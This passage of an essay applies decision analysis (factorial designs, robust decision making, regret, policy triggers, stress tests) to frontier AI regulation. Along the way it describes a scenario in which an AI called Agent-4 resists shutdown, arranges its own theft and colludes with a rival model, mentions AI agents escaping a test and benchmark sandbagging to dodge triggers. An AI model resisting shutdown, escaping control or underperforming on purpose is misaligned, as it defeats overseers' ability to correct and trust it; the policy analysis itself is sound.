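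The same method can show which of several uncertainties deserves research. Suppose the rule's losses also depend on whether the testers are good or poor, and the two are equally likely.

| Loss with the rule | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Good testers | 18 | 23 |
| Poor testers | 22 | 47 |

These figures average to the same 20 and 35 as before. If the legislature learned only how good the testers were, it would adopt the rule with good testers, for an expected loss of 20, and reject it with poor ones, for an expected loss of 30. The average is 25, so learning this is worth 1. Learning only the rate of progress is worth 6. Learning both is also worth 6, rather than the sum of 7, because once the legislature knows the rate of progress, the testers' quality never changes its choice. If progress is fast, adopting the rule is better even with poor testers, since the expected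 loss is 47 with the rule and 60 without it. The analyst should therefore calculate the value of a combination of studies directly rather than add up their separate values.

All of this assumes that the rule does not itself change the rate of progress, although developers might well react to it.

### Full and fractional factorial designs

Many policy questions involve more than two factors. In a full factorial design, the analyst runs every combination of the factors' levels. With k factors at two levels each, this takes 2^k scenarios, so five factors take 32. She can use the 32 results to estimate the overall average, 5 main effects, 10 interactions between pairs of factors and 16 interactions among three or more.

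A panel of experts could hardly answer every question for all 32 scenarios, though a computer model might run them overnight. Runge and colleagues add that a large factorial design is even harder to interpret and communicate than to carry out. They suggest a fractional factorial design, in which the analyst runs only a carefully chosen subset of the scenarios. This table shows one way to choose 8 of the 32.

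| | Testing rule | AI progress | Repair of software flaws | Defence spending | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Slow | Late | High | Open |
| 2 | No | Slow | Prompt | High | Closed |
| 3 | No | Fast | Late | Low | Open |
| 4 | No | Fast | Prompt | Low | Closed |
| 5 | Yes | Slow | Late | Low | Closed |
| 6 | Yes | Slow | Prompt | Low | Open |
| 7 | Yes | Fast | Late | High | Closed |
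| 8 | Yes | Fast | Prompt | High | Open |

Each level appears in four scenarios, and any two levels of different factors appear together in two. The other factors are therefore balanced between the four scenarios with the rule and the four without it, so the analyst can compare the two groups. The comparison works well if the factors do not interact.

It can go badly wrong if they do. Defence spending is high in exactly the scenarios that combine the rule with fast progress, or no rule with slow progress. Suppose that spending, repairs and openness have no effect, so the losses are the same as in the testing-rule example. The scenarios with high spending have losses of 10, 10, 35 and 35, an average of 22.5. Those with low spending have losses of 60, 60, 20 and 20, an average of 40. Defence spending seems to save $17.5 billion, although it does nothing. This apparent saving is half of the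 $35 billion interaction between the rule and the rate of progress.

Statisticians call two effects aliases when a design cannot separate them. In these eight scenarios, every main effect is aliased with at least one two-factor interaction. For instance, the effect of open models is aliased with the interaction between the rule and repairs. The rule's own main effect is aliased with two interactions, between progress and spending and between repairs and openness. More runs of the same eight scenarios would not help, because the analyst left out the combinations needed to separate these effects.

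This trade-off serves a legislator poorly, because she most needs to know how the rule's effect depends on the rate of progress. With 16 well-chosen scenarios, the analyst could estimate every main effect and every pairwise interaction separately, as long as interactions among three or more factors were negligible.

If she can run only eight scenarios, she could drop openness and build four backgrounds from the other three uncertainties: fast progress with prompt repairs and high spending, fast progress with late repairs and low spending, slow progress with prompt repairs and low spending, and slow progress with late repairs and high spending. She would run each background with and without the rule. This shows how the rule's effect depends on each of the three uncertainties, provided that no two of them jointly change that effect. She still could not distinguish the main effect of fast progress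 from an interaction between repairs and spending. That ambiguity concerns how bad the future will be, so it matters less to someone choosing a policy.

The COVID-19 hub used a fractional design of this kind in Round 11, its first on Omicron. Runge and colleagues explain that one of the two axes combined ease of spread with immune escape, while the other was severity. Crossing all three factors would have needed eight scenarios. The hub ran four by always pairing easier spread with low immune escape, and less easy spread with higher immune escape.

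The projections could therefore show the effect of severity, but not the separate effects of spread and immune escape. If one pair of scenarios had more hospitalisations than the other, the difference might have come from easier spread, from less immune escape, or from both partly cancelling out. A different choice of four scenarios would have separated the three main effects, but each would have been an alias of an interaction. It would also have included a variant that both spread easily and escaped immunity, and another that did neither. The hub's choice was probably better for its purpose. Either trait could explain Omicron's rapid growth, so a variant with both might have grown faster than the real one, and a variant with neither might have grown more slowly. Hospitals also needed to know how many patients to expect more than which trait was responsible.

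### Two changes at once in a variant of AI 2027

Someone who writes scenarios as stories can run into the same problem without noticing, because the story gives a reason for everything that happens. *AI 2027*, by the research group AI Futures Project, describes a future in which one company, OpenBrain, dominates the American AI race. In one of its endings, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with its developers' and shuts it down. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant with two main changes, which the text calls "independent variables". OpenBrain now has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists shutdown.

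| | Agent-4 does not resist | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant American company | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | No scenario |
| Close American rivals | No scenario | The 2026 variant |

The variant goes very differently. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, cooperates with a Chinese model, and later has its weights, the numbers that make up the model, released across the internet. A reader might conclude that competition between American companies is dangerous. But the difference between the two stories combines three things:

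outcome with both changes − outcome with neither = effect of rivals + effect of resistance + interaction,

where each effect is for one change alone. Suppose the chance that people lose control of AI is 20 percent in the original story and 50 percent in the variant (both numbers are invented). The 30-point increase could come entirely from the rivals or entirely from Agent-4's resistance. It is also possible that resistance adds 40 points and the rivals take away 10. A government should worry about close competition in the first case and might welcome it in the last.

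The story contains reasons to believe either. Rivalry makes the companies reluctant to slow down. But a rival's model helps the government test Agent-4, and when the President orders Agent-4's shutdown, the government can transfer most of OpenBrain's computing power to the rival. Two more stories, one for each empty cell, would help readers judge which influence is stronger.

The variant also changes some smaller assumptions. It is slightly easier to give models the goals their developers intend, the American government reacts more competently, and the AI's ability to persuade people matters more. The AI Futures Project discloses these changes, and kept the original dates because "changing too many independent variables at once would muddy the analysis". It also thinks many of the same dynamics would appear if the events took place in 2030 or 2035. This implies that the dates hardly interact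 with the other factors, a claim that only a version with later dates could explore.

Because the variant is a story, it does not need to isolate causes. It may be most useful for suggesting possibilities that a list of factors would miss, such as an AI that deliberately lets spies steal it. An analyst could then treat that possibility as an uncertainty and cross it with a policy, such as stricter security at AI companies.

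### Safeguards in a biosecurity survey

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute came much closer to a crossed design. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how much language models might raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025.

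The participants first estimated the risk for 2028 without any conditions, then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical AI capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at troubleshooting virology experiments.

For the policy part, the institute asked participants to assume that AI had enabled either 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus, and then to consider two sets of safeguards. The first would require AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, or tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen customers and orders.

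| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards removed 0.85 percentage points, about two-thirds of the risk. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, that means 850 fewer expected deaths a year. The two sets together also brought the risk close to 0.3 percent when AI had helped only 10 percent of non-experts.

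These results are useful to a government in a way that the institute's slow and rapid scenarios are not, because a government could require closed weights or order screening. The 0.3 percent is an overall forecast that already includes some chance that AI gains these capabilities and some chance that governments adopt safeguards, so it cannot serve as the missing cell of a two-by-two table. To calculate the interaction, an analyst would also need estimates for a world without these capabilities, both with and without safeguards.

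She can still put a rough limit on it. If the risk without the capability is no higher than 0.3 percent, safeguards cannot remove more than 0.3 points there, compared with 0.85 points when half of non-experts can make influenza. The benefit is therefore at least 0.55 points larger with the capability. This is only an approximation because it treats the medians as though they came from one person. It suggests that a government should want the safeguards whether or not the capability arrives if it thinks their drawbacks are small, and should reject them in both cases if it thinks the drawbacks are worse than 0.85 points of risk. Learning whether AI has the capability would change the decision only for governments between these two positions.

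The comparison measures only the benefit, as in most of the COVID-19 hub's rounds on vaccination. The government has to account for the drawbacks separately, such as slower research at laboratories that order DNA and the loss of open models for people who use them harmlessly.

The AI safeguards also combine two policies, anti-jailbreak measures and closed weights, that a legislature might want to consider separately. In its key findings, the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the fall to 0.4 percent to anti-jailbreak measures and screening, but the condition it described to participants also required closed weights. A legislature that allowed open release would probably not get the whole reduction, because someone who has a model's weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A legislator who read only the key findings might miss this.

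### What happened to the capabilities

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match the top virology team, one of the study's conditions, until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended. The institute thinks models had probably also reached another listed capability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

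TIME's headline was that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, since 1.5 percent is five times 0.3 percent. This assumes that experts would give the same answer after the event as they gave to a hypothetical question, and they might not. An expert who expects AI to pass a test after 2030 may imagine that an AI which passes it much earlier must also be good at many other things. When the real model passes without those other skills, the expert could reasonably conclude that the test was easier than expected, rather than that the risk had risen fivefold.

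A later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, gives some support to this explanation. It covered 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, and the researchers began planning it in August 2025, months after o3's result. The median forecast for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, not 1.5 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the participants differed and the new definition also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Some participants may also have expected safeguards to work. Still, if experts had raised their estimates as much as the 2025 study implied, the new median should have been considerably higher.

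The second survey was about a randomised trial of practical laboratory work. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, such as growing human cells. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use language models from the summer of 2025, including some models without their biosecurity safeguards.

| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
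|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts greatly overestimated how long AI would take to pass the virology test, and then how much it would help novices in the laboratory. The trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI, because each group had only about 76 people and the results correspond to five successes without language models and four with them. It also cannot show what effect newer models would have.

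The safeguards questions assumed that AI would enable 10 or 50 percent of non-experts to make influenza. In the trial, about 5 percent of the novices with language models completed three tasks that forecasters consider closely related. The fact that models had passed the virology test is therefore not enough reason to treat the 50 percent level as the present situation. An analyst using the 2025 estimates for a decision today would do better to condition on the kind of practical success that the trial measured, which is closer to the harm.

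Parry and colleagues asked respondents for that kind of conditional estimate. Of the 65 people who answered again after the trial, 26 lowered their forecasts of a major outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The researchers also asked what respondents would forecast if Active Site repeated the trial with models from 2026. If 25 percent of novices with language models succeeded and 5 percent of those without them did, the median forecast would rise to 0.7 percent.

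Analysts can use these answers to estimate whether another trial could change a policy. Suppose a government would require DNA companies to screen orders if it thought the annual risk was above 0.5 percent. It would not act on an estimate of 0.2 or 0.3 percent, but a trial with a 25 percent success rate would raise its estimate above the threshold, so the trial could be valuable. The same trial would be worth much less to a government with a threshold of 0.1 percent, which already has reason to act and would be stopped only by a very reassuring result.

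The expected value also depends on how likely the surprising result is. The median respondent predicted that 7 percent of novices with language models would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11 percent in a 2030 one, and the middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6 to 7.5 percent. Based on these forecasts, the government with the 0.5 percent threshold should expect the trial not to change its policy. But it should probably use a much wider range, because the same group had just predicted 27 percent for a trial that found 5 percent, and experts in the earlier survey had misjudged the virology test by years. A wider range would make the trial more valuable to the government.

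## Comparing policies when probabilities are disputed

In the testing-rule example, the legislature should adopt the rule if it thinks the chance of fast AI progress is above 29 percent. An expert who puts the chance at 10 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent would therefore recommend opposite votes. The average of their estimates is 35 percent, which supports the rule but is unlikely to persuade the first expert.

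Experts disagree widely about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of AGI, which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s. The median in a large 2023 survey of researchers was 2047, while some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within four years. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Because AGI has not arrived, no one can identify the best forecasters of it by their record.

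RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know, or do not agree on, how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. Water planners, climate researchers and bank supervisors have found ways to study such situations without first agreeing on probabilities, but hardly anyone has tried their methods on frontier AI.

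### Running policies through many futures

Robust decision making grew out of an argument at the RAND Corporation about computer models of combat. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, a British fleet needed weeks to reach them, and sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered how that insight could be useful if nobody could trust the predictions.

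Analysts can still use an unreliable model to find where a plan would fail. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim of the method as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts usually begin by sorting the parts of the problem into four categories, abbreviated XLRM.

| Letter | Meaning | Testing-rule example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties | Rate of AI progress, quality of testers, cost of delays |
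| L | Policy levers | Whether to require testing, and for how long |
| R | Relationships that connect actions to outcomes | A model of how testing affects damage and delay |
| M | Measures of performance | Losses over four years |

The analyst then runs every policy through the same large sample of futures, without saying how likely each future is. She looks for the conditions in which a policy does badly, changes the policy to cope with them, and runs it again.

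In an early application, RAND researchers compared four climate policies: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs. They searched for the most varied futures that still fitted the record of economic growth and energy use from 1950 to 2000, and kept 1,611 of them. Emissions in the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten across this set.

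The tax alone and the combined policy consistently did better than the other two. The tax alone was best if climate damage was small and new technology spread easily, and the combination was best otherwise. The researchers charted which policy was best for each pairing of the probability of high damage with the probability of obstacles to new technology. Readers with firm views on both probabilities could look up the best policy for their own estimates. The chart was also useful to readers without firm views, because it showed that the combined policy was best over the larger area and only slightly worse than the tax elsewhere. Finally, a computer search of the inputs the researchers had not yet explored found no future that contradicted their conclusion.

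No published study seems to have applied this whole process to a frontier AI policy. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues for scenario planning, a broader family of methods, because neither AI expertise nor forecasting techniques give reliable predictions. But the scenarios would often have to come from the same AI experts. In the discussion of that paper, one participant argues that scenarios built from expert forecasts can predict no better than the forecasts do. Another replies that grouping the forecasts might improve on them when experts disagree. Robust decision making depends less on prediction than on whether the sample contains the futures in which a policy would fail, and experts who share a blind spot could all miss those futures.

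The relationships are a greater obstacle. The climate model had to reproduce 50 years of data, which ruled out many combinations of inputs. An AI model would have little history to reproduce, so almost any combination might pass that test, and for any policy, the analyst could find a future in which it fails.

### Finding the conditions in which a policy fails

Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to find short descriptions that fit most of the futures in which a policy fails. Suppose an analyst runs the testing rule through 1,000 futures, counting it as a failure whenever it costs more than it saves, and it fails in 200 of them (the numbers are invented). A legislator can't read 200 futures, but she could use a description such as "progress is slow and delays are expensive".

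The most common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, sets out its steps:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. For each uncertain input, consider cutting off a thin slice at the low end or the high end, for example the 10 percent of remaining runs with the fastest progress.
3. Make whichever single cut leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
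4. Repeat until few runs remain. This is called peeling, and it produces a series of ever smaller boxes.
5. Choose a box from the series and try expanding it, as long as the share of failures inside does not fall. This is called pasting.

To help choose a box, the analyst can use density, the share of runs in the box that are failures, and coverage, the share of all failures that are in the box.

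| Box | Runs inside | Failures inside | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 100% |
| After 1 cut | 900 | 198 | 22% | 99% |
| After 13 cuts | 254 | 160 | 63% | 80% |
| After 22 cuts | 98 | 90 | 92% | 45% |

Almost all the cases in the last box are failures, but the box leaves out more than half of all failures. It may also set limits on five or six inputs, which makes it hard to explain. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) stresses that no box is best on density, coverage and simplicity at once, so the analyst has to use judgement. A legislator would probably prefer the box after 13 cuts if it limited only the rate of progress and the cost of delay. She could then amend the bill, perhaps by capping how long testing may hold up a release, and ask the analyst to rerun the analysis.

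EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* applies PRIM to a published set of 882 runs of an energy model, of which 89 are of interest. The smallest box contains only cases of interest, but it captures just 51 percent of them (its coverage) and restricts six of the nine inputs. A larger box restricts four inputs and has 75 percent coverage, and 77 percent of the runs inside it are of interest (its density). One of the four restrictions is not statistically significant, and dropping it leaves a three-input box with 76 percent coverage and 72 percent density. The software then looks for a second box to describe the remaining 21 cases but finds none that is good enough. About a quarter of the cases of interest therefore have no simple description, and a planner who prepared only for the three-input box would miss them.

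PRIM also needs many runs. Arzamasov found that with few runs, the boxes depend heavily on which futures were sampled. His remedy is to train a second, faster statistical model on the runs, use it to label many more futures, and apply PRIM to those. In his tests, this cut the number of original runs needed by 75 percent on average. The method might help if the AI model were slow to run. If the runs were answers from an expert panel, the second model would extend the experts' beliefs to futures they had never considered, so the analyst should show them some of the new labels and ask whether they agree.

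Analysts who cannot agree on probabilities usually sample each input evenly across its range. A density of 63 percent therefore means that the rule fails in 63 percent of the sampled futures in the box, not that it has a 63 percent chance of failing if those conditions hold. Similarly, the rule's success in 800 of 1,000 runs does not mean that it is 80 percent likely to succeed, because it would have failed more often if the analyst had included slower rates of progress.

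### Choosing by regret

Knowing when each policy fails does not settle which to choose. One approach is to compare regret, the extra loss from a policy compared with the best policy for that future:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s),

where L is the expected loss, as before, and b runs over all the available policies. In the testing-rule example, the best option costs $10 billion if progress is slow and $35 billion if it is fast. This gives the following regrets, in billions of dollars.

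| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing rule | 10 − 10 = 0 | 60 − 35 = 25 | 25 |
| Testing rule | 20 − 10 = 10 | 35 − 35 = 0 | 10 |

A legislature that wants to minimise its largest regret would adopt the rule. Minimising the largest loss can lead to a different choice. Suppose that fast progress cost $100 billion without a rule and $98 billion with one, while the losses with slow progress stayed the same. A legislature minimising its largest loss would still adopt the rule. But the rule would save only $2 billion if progress were fast and waste $10 billion if it were slow, so a legislature minimising its largest regret would choose to have no rule.

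Minimising the largest regret uses no probabilities, but with two policies and two futures it always picks the same policy as treating the futures as equally likely, so it is not neutral between the experts. The expert who puts fast progress at 10 percent would still expect the rule to lose money and has no reason to change his mind.

The choice also depends on which futures are in the set. Adding a future in which the rule costs $30 billion more than it saves would raise the rule's largest regret to $30 billion and reverse the recommendation, however unlikely that future was. Adding an option can also reverse the recommendation, even if that option is itself rejected. Suppose someone proposes to scrap the existing safety rules as well, which would bring a net gain of $10 billion if progress is slow and a loss of $90 billion if it is fast. The legislature would reject this option because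 it has the largest regret of all, at $55 billion. But its gain under slow progress raises the testing rule's largest regret to $30 billion, while the largest regret from having no testing rule stays at $25 billion. The legislature would therefore reject the testing rule too.

For these reasons, analysts often apply a less strict test, choosing the policy whose regret stays below a set limit in the widest range of futures. With a limit of $10 billion, the testing rule passes in both futures here, and having no rule passes in one. This test reduces the influence of a single extreme future, but its result still depends on the range of futures considered and the limit chosen.

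Sarma and colleagues discuss a common argument for early preparation based on regret: if AGI comes soon, being unprepared would be disastrous, while preparing too early would only waste some money. They also present the counterargument that early regulation could favour large companies over small ones, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research without anyone later knowing what was lost. They warn that, taken to extremes, the regret argument can justify almost any spending on precaution, since someone can always point to a worse catastrophe. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise in evaluating AI. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle the vote on the testing rule, because the rule's value depends on how fast AI improves.

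### Triggers for revising a policy

A legislature can also reduce its regret by planning to revise its policy. Suppose, as before, that losses build up evenly over four years and that the rate of progress becomes clear after the first year.

| Plan | Regret with slow progress | Regret with fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the rule | 0 | 25 |
| Adopt it permanently | 10 | 0 |
| Wait, then adopt it if progress is fast | 0 | 6.25 |
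| Adopt it now, then repeal it if progress is slow | 2.5 | 0 |

The two experts would still disagree about the first year, and the best choice still switches at a 29 percent chance of fast progress. But each mistake now causes a quarter of the loss, so their disagreement matters much less.

They also need an observable sign of fast progress. Suppose they agree that, within a year, AI would complete two-week software projects unaided with a probability of 90 percent if progress is fast and 20 percent if it is slow. If this happens, the expert who started at 10 percent should raise his estimate to

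(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 33 percent,

which is high enough to support the rule. If it does not happen, the expert who started at 60 percent should lower hers to 16 percent and support repeal. They can therefore agree on what to do after a year without agreeing on how likely fast progress is. An expert who started at 80 percent would still be at 33 percent after a negative result and would want to keep the rule, so a trigger cannot reconcile everyone.

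Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research. They argue that either event should make planners revise scenarios in which AGI is far off. They also think different policies need different triggers. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before release, while help for displaced workers can respond to job losses, as long as governments have built the programmes in advance. These triggers fit with their call for conditional questions. If forecasters estimate how a rule's benefit would change once a given capability appears, legislators know in advance why that capability matters.

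But they caution against automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy did not change dramatically in response. They conclude that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that their significance can always be disputed. The same history could also support trip wires, since governments that wait to debate each milestone may never act on any. A compromise would be to make the review automatic and leave the decision open. For example, a law could require a vote within 60 days of the trigger, or let the testing rule expire after a year unless the legislature renews it.

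The measurement needs as much care as the threshold. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated cheating, so a trigger set at 80 hours, or two working weeks, might or might not have been met. The share of AI research that AI automates is even harder for outsiders to check, because developers hold the best data. Sarma and colleagues also describe Meta submitting a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard. A developer could similarly avoid a trigger by submitting a version that does badly. An independent body should therefore test the model that the developer actually uses.

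### How climate researchers divided the work

Climate researchers faced a different problem, because they needed many specialised teams to study the same futures without waiting for one another. In earlier sets of scenarios, economists first projected population, economic growth and emissions. Climate modellers then calculated the warming, and other researchers used the results to study crops, floods and health. By the time the last group started, the economic assumptions were often several years old.

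From about 2007, researchers reorganised the process to start in the middle, with four chosen levels of radiative forcing, the extra energy the atmosphere traps. The four Representative Concentration Pathways reach about 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Climate modellers could run these immediately, because the climate responds mainly to the gases in the air and hardly at all to why people emitted them.

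Meanwhile, other teams wrote five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe population, wealth, inequality and technology in worlds without new climate policy. A third component, the shared policy assumptions, describes when and how countries cut emissions. Researchers can combine these in a table, with the socioeconomic pathways as rows and the forcing levels as columns, and use the policy assumptions to explain how a given society reaches a given forcing level.

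Comparing two columns in the same row shows what climate policy achieves in one kind of society, and comparing two rows in the same column shows how much the harm from the same warming depends on wealth and inequality. Some cells are empty because modellers found no way for a world of rival regions to limit radiative forcing to 2.6 W/m².

Nobody appears to have built a similar system for AI. The closest may be the Forecasting Research Institute's slow and rapid scenarios, since one panel used the same two scenarios to answer questions about cybercrime, disease and catastrophe. But those scenarios describe AI in 2030 and do not give year-by-year values that another team could use in its own model. A shared capability pathway might state the length of hacking task that the best model can complete in each year, and specialists in cyberattacks, banking and hospitals could work from it separately.

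The division would be less clear than in climate science. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but a capable model is more dangerous if anyone can download it, so an AI pathway would need to specify access as well as capability. Policy and incidents can also change the path of AI within months, whereas the climate takes decades to respond to a change in emissions.

### Leaving out probabilities, and the dispute over the highest pathway

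Those who defended leaving probabilities off the climate pathways argued that future emissions depend on political decisions, including those of the scenarios' readers, and that past frequencies are a poor guide to those decisions. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that readers would then assign their own probabilities, which would probably be worse than the experts'.

The later use of RCP8.5, the highest pathway, suggests that he had a point. It came from the upper end of published projections without climate policy, but many researchers called it "business as usual" and used it as the baseline for estimating climate damage. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, because the pathway generally requires coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. A baseline with too much warming also exaggerates a policy's effect, because some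 of the emissions the policy appears to prevent would not have happened anyway.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that its cumulative emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of actual emissions, and thought it was the best match for the emissions expected until mid-century under current and stated policies. Other researchers value it because its strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a model. It can also represent futures in which thawing soils and other natural sources release more carbon than expected.

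These are good reasons to run the pathway, but weaker reasons to treat it as the expected future. The pathways had barely separated by 2020, so the match up to that year is weak evidence about 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still used scenarios with very high emissions in its 2021 report, while noting that recent changes in the energy sector made them unlikely.

Designers of AI scenarios could avoid some of this trouble by stating what each level is for, such as "a severe case for testing defences" or "a continuation of last year's trend". They should also review the labels often. In climate science, a future that many people treated as normal came to look extreme, while in AI a future that seems extreme can come to look normal within months. This happened when a model matched the top virology team years before most forecasters expected.

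### One severe scenario for every company

A bank supervisor can test which banks would survive a crash without knowing how likely a crash is. In a stress test, the supervisor publishes a hypothetical path for the economy, and either the supervisor or the banks estimate how each bank would fare. In the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2024, unemployment rose to 10 percent, house prices fell by 36 percent and commercial property prices by 40 percent. Banks in the European Union's test project their own losses using a common method, and supervisors challenge the results. The Federal Reserve uses its own models with data from the banks, and the results help determine how much capital each bank must hold.

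Because every bank faces the same scenario, differences between their results come from the banks themselves and from how well they are modelled. But a single scenario can miss the danger that later occurs. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rising rates had cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but that scenario would not have tested its exposure to rising rates.

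No regulator is known to have run a common test of this kind on frontier developers. The stress-testing that Sarma and colleagues recommend is an outside review of influential forecasting models, not of developers. A test for developers would need a path as specific as those used in bank stress tests. In one hypothetical path, criminals copy the weights of each company's most capable model on March 1, remove its safeguards by April 1 and use it against hospitals until the end of the year. Another path could begin with AI agents escaping from a test, as OpenAI's agents did before attacking Hugging Face.

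Next, the supervisor would have to choose what the companies report. Developers have no standard measure like banks' ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. For the theft, each company might report how long it would take to notice, which attacks the stolen model could carry out, and how quickly it could warn software makers about the flaws the model can find. Those answers are more reliable than a company's estimate of the total damage, which depends on hospitals, police and other parties it knows little about. The supervisor could combine these answers with its own model of how attacks spread.

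Companies would have an incentive to give reassuring answers, so the supervisor would need access to their systems and staff who could repeat some of the tests. It would also need to decide how much to publish, because a detailed account of how long each developer takes to notice a theft would help thieves, whereas a bank test's imaginary recession is safe to publish. Poor results would need to have consequences, as they do for banks, which must hold more capital if they do badly. A developer might have to improve its security before training a larger model, and imposing that requirement would probably take new legislation.

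To compare policies, the supervisor would have to run the test more than once, for example with the companies' present security and again with the security that a proposed law would require. The test should also include a mild path, because a severe path alone would favour strict policies. Bank supervisors usually publish a baseline path as well as a severe one, and a supervisor of AI developers could use a baseline to estimate what the extra security costs in a year with no attempted thefts.

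## Developer decisions as drivers of risk

Averages are a poor guide to how frontier AI developers will behave because there are only a handful of them, whereas epidemic modellers can usually average over the behaviour of millions of people. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 50 percent chance of evading a rule, the share that evaded it would almost certainly be between 45 and 55 percent. With three companies, there is a one in eight chance that all of them evade it and the same chance that none does. Real developers also watch one another, so they are probably more likely to act alike than independent companies would be.

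How long a company runs its tests is a lever for the company and an uncertainty for a regulator, but it may also depend on the regulator's own lever, which makes the scenarios harder to design. Whether a new virus variant appears this autumn hardly depends on the government's booster recommendations, so a designer can combine the two freely. But if she combined having or not having a testing rule with developers hiding or not hiding models to avoid it, one of the four scenarios would make no sense, because developers would be avoiding a rule that did not exist.

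### How a response can reverse the ranking

The testing-rule example assumed that developers would comply and otherwise carry on as before. When progress is fast, they might instead keep their riskiest models in-house, where a rule about releases does not apply. Their staff and software would still use these models, so a model could escape or help someone steal data, and outsiders would find out later. This would raise the loss under the rule when progress is fast from $35 billion to $55 billion.

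| Loss in billions of dollars | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| No testing rule | 10 | 60 |
| Testing rule, developers comply | 20 | 35 |
| Testing rule, developers shift risky use in-house | 20 | 55 |

With a 40 percent chance of fast progress, the expected loss is now 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 55 = $34 billion under the rule and $30 billion without it, so the ranking reverses. The rule saves only $5 billion if progress is fast and costs $10 billion if progress is slow. The legislature should adopt the rule only if it thinks the chance of fast progress is above two-thirds, compared with 29 percent before.

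If q is the chance that developers would shift use in-house, the expected loss under the rule is $(26 + 8q) billion. The rule is better when q is below one half. When q is one half, finding out the developers' response before voting would be worth $2 billion, because the legislature could adopt the rule if developers would comply and reject it if they wouldn't.

Considering the response can also suggest a better rule. Suppose the legislature could extend the testing requirement to internal use, at an extra cost of $2 billion whatever the rate of progress. The losses would then be 22 and 37, and the expected loss 28. The extended rule is better than no rule, and it is better than the original rule if q is above 25 percent.

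The designer can include the response without doubling the table. Here the response arises only when there is a rule and progress is fast, so covering the original rule takes five scenarios rather than eight.

### Three ways to represent developers

| Representation | What the designer supplies | What she gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path | Each developer's choices in each scenario | The outcome if developers behave as stated | Policy changes nothing that developers do, unless she rewrites the path |
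| Reaction rule | Triggers, responses and delays | Choices that vary with capabilities, rivals, incidents or policy | Companies may break or replace the rule, especially under a new policy |
| Strategic model | Each developer's options, goals and information | Choices that no developer would gain by changing alone | The payoffs are guesses, and the model may allow several outcomes |

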